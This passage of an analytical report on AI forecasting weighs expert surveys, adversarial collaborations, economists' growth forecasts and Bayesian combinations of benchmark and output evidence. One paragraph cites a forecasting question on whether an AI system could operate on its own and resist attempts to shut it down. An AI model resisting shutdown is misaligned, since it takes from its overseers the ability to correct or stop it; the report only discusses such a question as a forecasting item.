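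The length of a pause matters more than the announcement. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, while Slowdown requires growth to fall by more than half. The September pause was broader, but by mid-November OpenAI had the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. So far the pauses have interrupted progress without changing its rate much. They would be stronger evidence for Slowdown if they lasted for months, or if several leading companies paused at the same time.

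## Expert judgement as evidence

Suppose a reader thinks Gradual change and Rapid change equally likely, and then sees benchmark results that favour Rapid change by 1.5 to 1. Her probability of Rapid change rises to 60%. She then learns that a well-known researcher also says 60%. If he started from even odds and has read the same results, his answer gives her no new evidence. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again, she counts the benchmarks twice and reaches 69%.

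His answer would be worth more if he had seen something she hadn't. Suppose he says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. To find the part that is new to her, she divides his present odds by his prior odds and by the likelihood ratio of the evidence they share:

3 / (1 × 1.5) = 2

She can then multiply her own odds of 1.5 to 1 by 2 to get 3 to 1 as well. The division assumes that his private evidence is independent of the benchmarks given each hypothesis. It also requires his prior, which surveys rarely collect, so in practice she has to judge how likely he is to know something she doesn't. He probably does if he is an engineer who has used unreleased models, but probably not if he is a commentator who follows the same news as her.

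An expert can also interpret shared evidence better than others. If he knows that one of the benchmarks has faulty tests, the analyst should correct her own likelihoods for that benchmark and leave his 75% estimate out of the calculation.

Agreement among many forecasters can come from a common source. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers differ much more. About half of those in a recent survey gave at least 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The models learned from much the same text, which probably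 included earlier surveys of this kind. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, all 241 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters under the dependence formula.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

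The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Outside events accounted for some of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

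The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that participants had made too little effort, lacked ability or misunderstood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 accounted for little of the gap. Different expectations about the long term had much more support as an explanation. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median probabilities were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

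The last explanation was a difference in worldview, which the institute often found behind disagreements about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and it trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

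The institute tested the explanation about 2030 by scoring questions on how much their answers would change people's forecasts. Each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after each answer. A question's value of information is how much its answer is expected to change one person's forecast, and its value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

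One of the institute's illustrations has a participant who puts catastrophe at 25%. She gives a question a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower her forecast to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average 25%, as they must if she is consistent. A "yes" would be evidence against catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of about 5, but she will probably get a "no", which hardly moves her. One measure of uncertainty, entropy, combines the two cases:

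−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1. For this participant it is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 after she learned the answer, a 5% reduction. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether ARC Evals, which later became METR, would find by 2030 that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. For the median pair of participants, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Almost all of the disagreement would therefore remain, even though this was one of the most informative questions that 22 people could devise in eight weeks.

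These groups shared most of their evidence and still differed by a factor of more than 100, so their forecasts mostly reflect different priors and views of what counts as a good argument. Anyone who treats either forecast as new evidence adopts that group's prior. However, the institute picked participants because they disagreed, so experts in general may be less divided.

### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

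The economists' 14% for rapid AI progress comes from a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. For this study the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It asked for forecasts of the American economy overall and under each of its three scenarios for AI progress. These are the median forecasts of annual growth:

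| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Medians leave out the chance of much higher growth, which matters more for Rapid change. The institute also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles and combined the answers into one distribution per group. For the economists, three quarters of that distribution lies below 3.44% and nine tenths below 4.56%. Interpolating between these points gives about a 17% chance that growth over 2025–2029 averages more than 4%. The same calculation for the rapid scenario gives 38%, but that scenario has only a 14% probability, so it contributes about 5 of the 17 percentage points. The rest comes from the slow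 and moderate scenarios, including cases in which the growth has nothing to do with AI.

These figures matter for the choice between Gradual and Rapid change because they separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. If Y is economic growth and S is the scenario, the law of total variance splits the spread of possible growth rates in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread that arises because average growth differs between scenarios. The institute then splits each term into the uncertainty that individual forecasters have and the disagreement between them. The economists' results for growth, and for the share of adults in the labour force, were:

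| Source of the variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Labour force share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement of either sort accounts for 16.4% of the variance in growth, and nearly all of that disagreement is about effects. The institute presents this as evidence against Cunningham's argument that forecasters mainly disagree about AI itself.

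The 0.3% is small because economists expect even rapid AI progress to add less than one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising that probability from 6.7% to 20% would increase expected growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. When they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

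The method does hide some disagreement about AI. The institute had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because it had asked for percentiles only overall and under rapid progress. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow scenario was, with a quarter giving it 16.8% or less and a quarter 60% or more. The analysis counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The median growth forecast was 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so as a rough estimate, the merged disagreement accounts for 1.7% of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about AI progress instead would leave about 14% for effects and 2% for AI progress, and the conclusion would not change. The institute adds that respondents may have pictured different capabilities under the same scenario, which would also inflate disagreement about effects.

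In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite at Anthropic. Among the company's staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree about how capable AI will become, but not about its effects.

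Both findings can be right, because the Chicago analysis compares economists with one another, while the Anthropic survey compares two groups with very different expectations of AI. So another year of steep benchmark gains might bring the public's views closer to those of Anthropic's staff, but it would do little to reduce the disagreement among economists. Reducing that disagreement would require evidence about how firms and markets respond to capable systems.

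### The wording of the question

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio reports the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence). Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098.

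An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes a similar gap in the previous round to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the question asks when occupations could be automated, whether or not anyone does it. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

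If the chance were the same every year from the end of 2024, a median of 2042 would imply a probability of about 18% by the end of 2029, and a median of 2098 about 5%. Even under one definition, the date can depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year in which the probability reaches a given level and others for the probability by a given year. Such differences in framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

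The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to what experts think. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. It sampled people who had published at six leading venues, where the biggest AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. However, researchers who replied in December 2024 had not seen the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, so a forecaster can use their answers as a prior and then update on those benchmarks without double counting.

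A published percentage sometimes measures something other than the probability of the event. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, at first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the panel had predicted what share of its own members would choose the "rapid" description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance that everybody would call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism. The 14% in the Chicago paper doesn't have this problem, because respondents estimated the probability that a panel would judge the rapid scenario the best overall match.

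### Track records

A good track record is the most direct reason to give weight to a forecaster's judgement, but there are few track records on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names the shortage of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of the field. Superforecasters have forecast accurately over several years, but on geopolitical questions, and it isn't clear how far that skill carries over to AI or to events decades away.

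The available results suggest that experts have underestimated benchmark progress. The institute's panel gave a median forecast of 14% for a coding benchmark on which a model then scored 33%. The forecast and the score may cover different problems, so easier questions could explain some of the difference.

Suppose a sound panel would underestimate progress this badly 15% of the time, and a panel that habitually underestimates progress would do so 50% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between the two would then be 77% sure that the panel habitually underestimates progress. Further misses would add less evidence if the same model caused them.

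More recent forecasts also imply slower growth than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions for METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. If the horizon kept doubling roughly every four months, as it had recently, it would pass six hours by year-end.

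The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for a horizon of eight hours. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, its doubling time would have to be more than two years, which is well within Slowdown. The experts may expect progress to slow that sharply. But they were asked for the length of the horizon in one question and the year it would reach eight hours in the other, so this could also be a framing effect like the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Superforecasters chose 2028, which is more consistent with their own forecast for 2026.

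A poor record on benchmarks is weak evidence about forecasts of economic growth. If the economists had underestimated AI and the right probability of rapid progress were 30% instead of 14%, expected growth under their own conditional forecasts would rise by only about 0.15 points. The institute's standing panel provides some support for this, since in February 2026 its members gave rapid progress higher probabilities than the Chicago respondents had but made similar economic forecasts. Judging how well economists forecast the effects of AI requires a record of such forecasts, and hardly any can be checked yet.

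### Averaging forecasts

A linear average adds the probabilities and divides by their number. For the final medians of 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration, it gives 10.1%. The alternative is to average the log-odds:

½ × [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

Here the two log-odds are −6.72 and −1.39. Their average, −4.06, corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of six.

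The linear average is what a person should believe if she gives each group's whole view a 50% chance of being right. It depends mostly on the higher number. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the linear average would still be 10.0%, while the log-odds average would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. The log-odds average therefore depends heavily on whether the sceptics say one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, so using it is sensible only if they can tell such small probabilities apart.

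The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the evidence favours catastrophe by 5 to 1 and both groups accept that ratio. Their forecasts become 0.6% and 55.6%. Averaging log-odds gives 8.0% whether one averages before or after the update. With linear averaging, updating the average of 10.1% gives 35.9%, but averaging the two updated forecasts gives only 28.1%. The lower figure is wrong for someone who began with equal trust in both groups, because the concerned group assigned the evidence a higher probability and her trust in it should therefore have risen from 50% to 64%. With those weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 35.9%.

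Neither average is right when forecasters have independent evidence. If two people each start at 50%, see different evidence and reach 70%, both averages are 70%, but multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 84%. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a proof that linear averages of well-calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated. It used a linear average anyway, to preserve the disagreement among economists. The one in six chance of growth above 4% comes from that average, so it may be too high.

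The linear average seems more reasonable for 0.12% and 20%, because the two groups hold different views of the world and someone whose estimate falls between theirs is probably unsure which view to believe. Averaging log-odds is better suited to forecasters who share a view of the world and differ only through errors of judgement. Someone who finds both averages arbitrary can keep the two forecasts as the ends of a range and use methods that do not require a single probability.

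## A calculation in which the kinds of evidence conflict

By late 2026 the best AI systems scored far higher on hard benchmarks than a year earlier, but most firms that used AI had gained little output or profit from it. The benchmark scores favour Rapid change over Gradual change, and the output figures favour the reverse. Bayes' rule can combine the two, but the answer depends on how much weight each kind of evidence gets and on whether their likelihood ratios should be multiplied at all.

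### Inputs and result

Every number in this table is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the method.

| | Slowdown | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the technical evidence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the mixed evidence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The technical evidence is the whole record of capability indices, task horizons, benchmarks and training compute, counted as one item because the results are so closely correlated. It favours Gradual change over Slowdown by 4 to 1, the same ratio the capability index gave by itself earlier, and Rapid change over Gradual change by only 1.5 to 1.

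The mixed evidence comes from studies in which AI has a larger effect on writing code than on releasing and selling products. It favours Gradual change over Rapid change by 2.5 to 1, compared with about 1.6 to 1 in the earlier calculation about lags. This calculation excludes adoption surveys because they barely help distinguish between the two hypotheses, and expert forecasts because most experts have seen the same study results.

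Multiplying each prior by both likelihoods gives:

Slowdown: 0.30 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018

Gradual change: 0.40 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.080

Rapid change: 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036

The total is 0.134, so the posteriors are 0.13, 0.60 and 0.27.

A reader with different priors can use the same evidence. The combined likelihoods of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.12 are in the ratio 3 to 10 to 6, so she multiplies her priors for Rapid change, Gradual change and Slowdown by 3, 10 and 6, then divides each result by their total. If she began with 70% on Rapid change, 20% on Gradual change and 10% on Slowdown, she ends with about 45% on Rapid change. A reader who began with 5%, 65% and 30% ends with about 2%. Both move towards Gradual change, and the gap between them on Rapid change narrows from 65 to about 43 percentage points.

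### Sensitivity to the weights

A person may distrust one kind of evidence, perhaps because she thinks that developers train their models for the benchmarks or that the output figures mostly concern outdated models. In the table below, half weight means tempering with an exponent of 0.5.

| Evidence used | Slowdown | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (priors) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
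| Technical only | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Mixed only | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Both at full weight | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Technical at full weight, mixed at half | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Technical at half weight, mixed at full | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The probability of Gradual change rises in every row. The technical evidence alone raises it by 3 points and the mixed evidence alone by 5. Together they raise it by 20, because the technical evidence counts against Slowdown, the mixed evidence counts against Rapid change, and Gradual change fits both kinds of evidence fairly well. With these likelihoods, the probability of Gradual change rises for any pair of weights between 0 and 1, unless both are 0.

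That result is less secure than it looks because it depends on the assumed likelihoods. The technical evidence raises the probability of Gradual change only if its likelihood under that hypothesis is above 0.35, the average of its likelihoods under the two rivals, weighted by their priors. The calculation assumes 0.4. If the likelihood were 0.3 instead, the technical evidence would lower the probability of Gradual change to 36%. For the mixed evidence, the threshold is 0.40 and the assumed likelihood is 0.5. The combined evidence has a wider margin, with a likelihood of 0.20 under Gradual change and a threshold of 0.09.

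The probability of Slowdown falls in every row except the one without technical evidence. But with the mixed evidence at full weight, it stays above its prior until the technical evidence has a weight of about 0.32.

The probability of Rapid change rises in two rows and falls in three. With the technical evidence at full weight, it falls below its prior of 0.30 if the mixed evidence has a weight above about 0.84, and rises above the prior if the weight is lower. Few people could defend a weight of 0.9 against one of 0.8. If someone had produced the mixed likelihoods by multiplying two equally strong studies as though they were independent, a correlation of only 0.19 between the studies would justify a weight of 0.84. So this evidence doesn't settle even whether the probability of Rapid change should rise or fall.

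Rapid change can become more probable while becoming less likely relative to Gradual change, because both can take probability from Slowdown. In the row with the mixed evidence at half weight, Rapid change rises from 0.30 to 0.37, but the odds of Gradual over Rapid also rise slightly, from 1.33 to 1.41. Rapid change gains on Gradual change only if the weight of the mixed evidence is below about 0.44. The claim that "the evidence supports Rapid change" could therefore mean that Rapid change has become more probable or that it has gained on Gradual change. For any weight between about 0.44 and 0.84, the first is true and the second is false.

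### When a hypothesis predicts the conflict

The calculation multiplied the two likelihoods under each hypothesis. This is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent given that hypothesis, and they probably aren't.

Under Gradual change, if models improve very fast and growth still stays ordinary until the end of 2029, something must be holding the economic effects back, which might be slow review, regulation, or a gap between benchmarks and real work. That obstacle would probably have kept the output figures low in 2026 as well. If models improved more slowly, growth could stay ordinary without an obstacle, and there would be less reason to expect low output figures. So under Gradual change, learning about the steep benchmark gains should make the weak output figures less surprising.

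Suppose that it raises their probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The joint likelihood under Gradual change is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 instead of 0.20. With that one number altered:

Prior × joint likelihood: 0.018; 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120; 0.036; total 0.174

Posterior: 0.10, 0.69 and 0.21

Gradual change rises from 60% to 69%, although the probability of each kind of evidence taken separately hasn't changed. (For the average to remain 0.5, weak output figures must have a probability of one third when the benchmark gains are not steep.) This correction can't raise Gradual change above 75%, because the joint likelihood can't exceed 0.4. Two results together can't be more probable than either one alone.

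It would be unfair to stop there, because Rapid change can predict the conflict too. Suppose it has two equally likely versions. In the research-first version described earlier, capabilities race ahead of use. Steep benchmark gains then have a probability of 0.9 and weak output figures 0.35. In the other version, firms everywhere put fairly ordinary models to work quickly, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, but the joint likelihood is:

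0.5 × 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.165

The simple product was 0.12. If this is the only correction, Rapid change has a posterior of 0.34, which is above its prior. Any joint likelihood above 0.14 would have raised its probability instead of lowering it. With both corrections, the posteriors are 0.10, 0.64 and 0.26, fairly close to those from simple multiplication. So an advocate who corrects the joint likelihood only for her own hypothesis can gain a considerable advantage, even if her argument is sound.

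The correction for Slowdown is small and goes the other way. If Slowdown is true and benchmark gains were steep in 2026, the late version is almost certainly the correct one. The output figures so far should then look as they do under Gradual change, so their likelihood under Slowdown is nearer 0.5 than 0.6.

### Three readings of the same conflict

People who follow AI closely have long known about this conflict. They mostly argue about what it means, and one can restate each position as a dispute about a number in the calculation.

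*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They do not expect capabilities to stall, but they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A better model changes society only after developers turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though its drawbacks are obvious.

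Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who came to favor their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. In this report's terms, they think steep benchmark gains are about as likely under Gradual change as under Rapid change.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts that some parts of the economy will adopt AI slowly but thinks this matters little. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the most important are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and the military. The companies face little regulation and know how to use their own systems. If AI speeds up their research enough, the resulting systems could help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere. On this view, ordinary firms should have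 weak output figures in 2026 even if rapid effects are coming, so such figures are about as likely under Rapid change as under Gradual change.

Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, was sceptical of near-term general intelligence in late 2025 and rejected both explanations. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a firm's internal messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could copy an instance that had already proved itself. If firms get little value from AI, he thinks the most likely reason is that the models lack something human workers have.

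Patel illustrates this with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each small part of their job. A laboratory has hundreds of such tasks, and they change from day to day. This would explain why models can be of limited use even when they do very well on benchmarks, where developers have paid experts to write examples of the skills being tested.

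Patel's argument could apply to the long run under any hypothesis, but it is most relevant to Slowdown. If the gains come from expensive training in one skill after another, they may stop when the money runs out. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to give a boost comparable to a new GPT generation. That makes a late slowdown more likely, so steep gains up to 2026 are less surprising under Slowdown.

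The next table changes one likelihood for each reading and keeps everything else the same, including the priors. The translation into numbers is rough, and none of these writers has endorsed it.

| Reading | Altered likelihood | Slowdown | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | None | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Effects are slow whatever the capabilities | Technical, under Rapid change: 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
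| Effects come after a lag | Mixed, under Rapid change: 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Models lack general abilities | Technical, under Slowdown: 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The probability of rapid change ranges from 20% to 48%, even though everyone in the table started from the same priors and saw the same results. They disagree about how likely those results would be under each hypothesis.

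A longer lag leaves less time for growth to pass 4% before the end of 2029, and the table does not account for this. If believing in long lags also means moving half of the prior on Rapid change to Gradual change, the posteriors become 0.10, 0.64 and 0.26, and the lag reading does not raise the probability of Rapid change.

Some people who expect AI to transform the world should therefore put most of their probability on Gradual change for this period. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, is an example. In *My AI Opinions* he defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He also gives a 25% chance that AI with the necessary abilities exists by 2027. If these two events, a gap under three years and capable AI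 by 2027, were independent, there would be about a 6% chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030. They are probably not independent, since AI that improves itself quickly might also help firms adopt it. Growth could also pass 4% with much less automation. But in the scenario he thinks most likely, output does not soar until the late 2030s.

The two better-known camps also disagree about the present. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys presumably asked different doctors different questions, but they can't both be a good measure of how far medicine has adopted AI, and each camp has chosen the one that supports its view.

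A similar dispute concerns the time people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the low share of hours shows that diffusion has barely begun. AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since Amazon matters even though most people spend only a few minutes a week on it. This is a reasonable objection to measuring influence by hours, but it is less convincing as an objection to using hours to forecast economic growth. A technology used for 2% of working hours would have to make those hours enormously more productive to raise total output much.

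These disputes depend on what causes delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing. AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the cars took so long because they needed so much data, and that later systems may need less. Slow diffusion so far is a good guide to what comes next if the limits are outside the models, but a poor one if they are in the models, because better models will remove them. The history of self-driving cars fits both explanations, because the cars needed a lot of data and collecting it on public roads required care.

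### What both camps expected

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. They expected adoption to be gradual until then, because when AI takes over one part of a job, another part becomes the bottleneck.

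They also agreed that AI systems might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unable, in 2029, to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. The apparent conflict between high scores and unreliable practical performance is therefore close to what both camps predicted, and it does little to favor either view. If Rapid change is given the same two likelihoods as Gradual change, 0.4 and 0.5, the posteriors are 0.11 for Slowdown, 0.51 for Gradual and 0.38 for Rapid. Slowdown loses probability, and the odds of Gradual over Rapid stay at 4 to 3.

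The overlap reflects real agreement. Kapoor and colleagues report that some of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

Since then the forecasts have diverged. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the *AI 2027* group found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

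All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

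Patel has also changed his mind somewhat. Another of Zvi Mowshowitz's posts, *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists him among those who updated towards shorter timelines after METR's report. Revenue, his own test, had already been giving evidence against his longer timelines. In December 2025 he argued that if models could do what knowledge workers do, customers would pay trillions of dollars a year for them, and he expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported revenues in the summer and autumn of 2026 add up to roughly $135 billion a year. That is still a small fraction of what knowledge workers earn, but it is well on the way to what he expected by 2030.

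Some supporters of the slow reading have not changed their view. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". This does not contradict Lifland and colleagues, whose argument is about what is happening inside a few companies.

### An observation that would separate them

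The most useful thing to observe would be output at ordinary firms in the year or two after AI systems take over most of the research at a leading AI company. The three readings differ on it:

- If AI takes over the research and output elsewhere then climbs steeply, the AI Futures authors were right about the lag.
- If AI takes over the research but output elsewhere keeps growing at an ordinary rate, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the main limits lie outside the technology.
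- If AI doesn't take over the research, even though benchmark scores keep rising and nobody deliberately slows development, the sceptics were probably right that the models lack something.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this test in advance. They write that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. But they claim that bottlenecks in the outside world would still remain, so ordinary growth after such a breakthrough would be strong evidence for their view. Today's ordinary growth is weak evidence for their view, because their opponents expected it too.

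The question about research could have an answer soon. Suppose the AI Futures view gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the other two views each give 5%. Its arrival by then would favour the AI Futures view by 12 to 1. If it did not arrive, the evidence against that view would be weaker, at about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 / 0.40). A long pause in development would leave the question open, since the forecast applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown.

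Before then, forecasters can watch how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at the leading companies. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made this its favourite way to forecast the automation of coding. It estimates how long the gain takes to double and extends the trend. If programmers go from working 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI to twice as fast, the gain has doubled, from 0.5 to 1. The method avoids a weakness of METR's time horizons, which is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation. It still provides no evidence about ordinary firms.

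Some companies already keep records that would allow a smaller test of why the gains from AI are delayed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a firm should get more out of the same model as its staff learn and its procedures change. If Patel is right, the gains should come mainly from better models. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not double their output until their ninth month with AI, but newer models kept arriving in those months, so either explanation could be right. Comparing early and late adopters would help separate the two explanations. If people who adopt AI a year later improve through the same stages at the same speed, learning is the main cause of the delay. If they start near the level that the early adopters took nine months to reach, the earlier models were limiting output, unless the late adopters learned from colleagues who had started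 before them.

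## Published scoring schemes and how they hold up

In the calculation above, a reader who disputes a likelihood can change it and see how the result changes. Published schemes seldom allow this. The first scheme below gives probabilities but omits the step used to derive them. The second has an explicit rule, but that rule can turn many pieces of weak evidence into near certainty.

### From signals to percentages

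The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is an outlook for European decision-makers that came out in March 2026. As of its August update, it gives probabilities to three projections for the next 36 months:

- Plateau (5%): AI capabilities improve only marginally on today's models.
- Continued Pace (50%): they keep improving at roughly the rate of recent years.
- Accelerated Pace (45%): gains compound, and AI begins to contribute to AI research.

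The projections differ only in the speed of technical progress. The institute treats adoption and policy as consequences of that speed, so the 45% is not a probability of Rapid change, which depends on economic growth. Plateau is also narrower than Slowdown. If capability growth fell to 40% of its earlier rate, that would count as Slowdown as defined here, but three years of such growth would exceed the marginal improvement that Plateau allows.

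The inputs are 21 signals, grouped under four drivers: new architectures, agents that carry out tasks on their own, the automation of AI research, and robotics. For each signal the institute describes the latest figures, adds a short verdict such as "Trending toward P3" (Accelerated Pace), and rates its confidence from "Low-Medium" to "High". It then sums up each driver in a few sentences.

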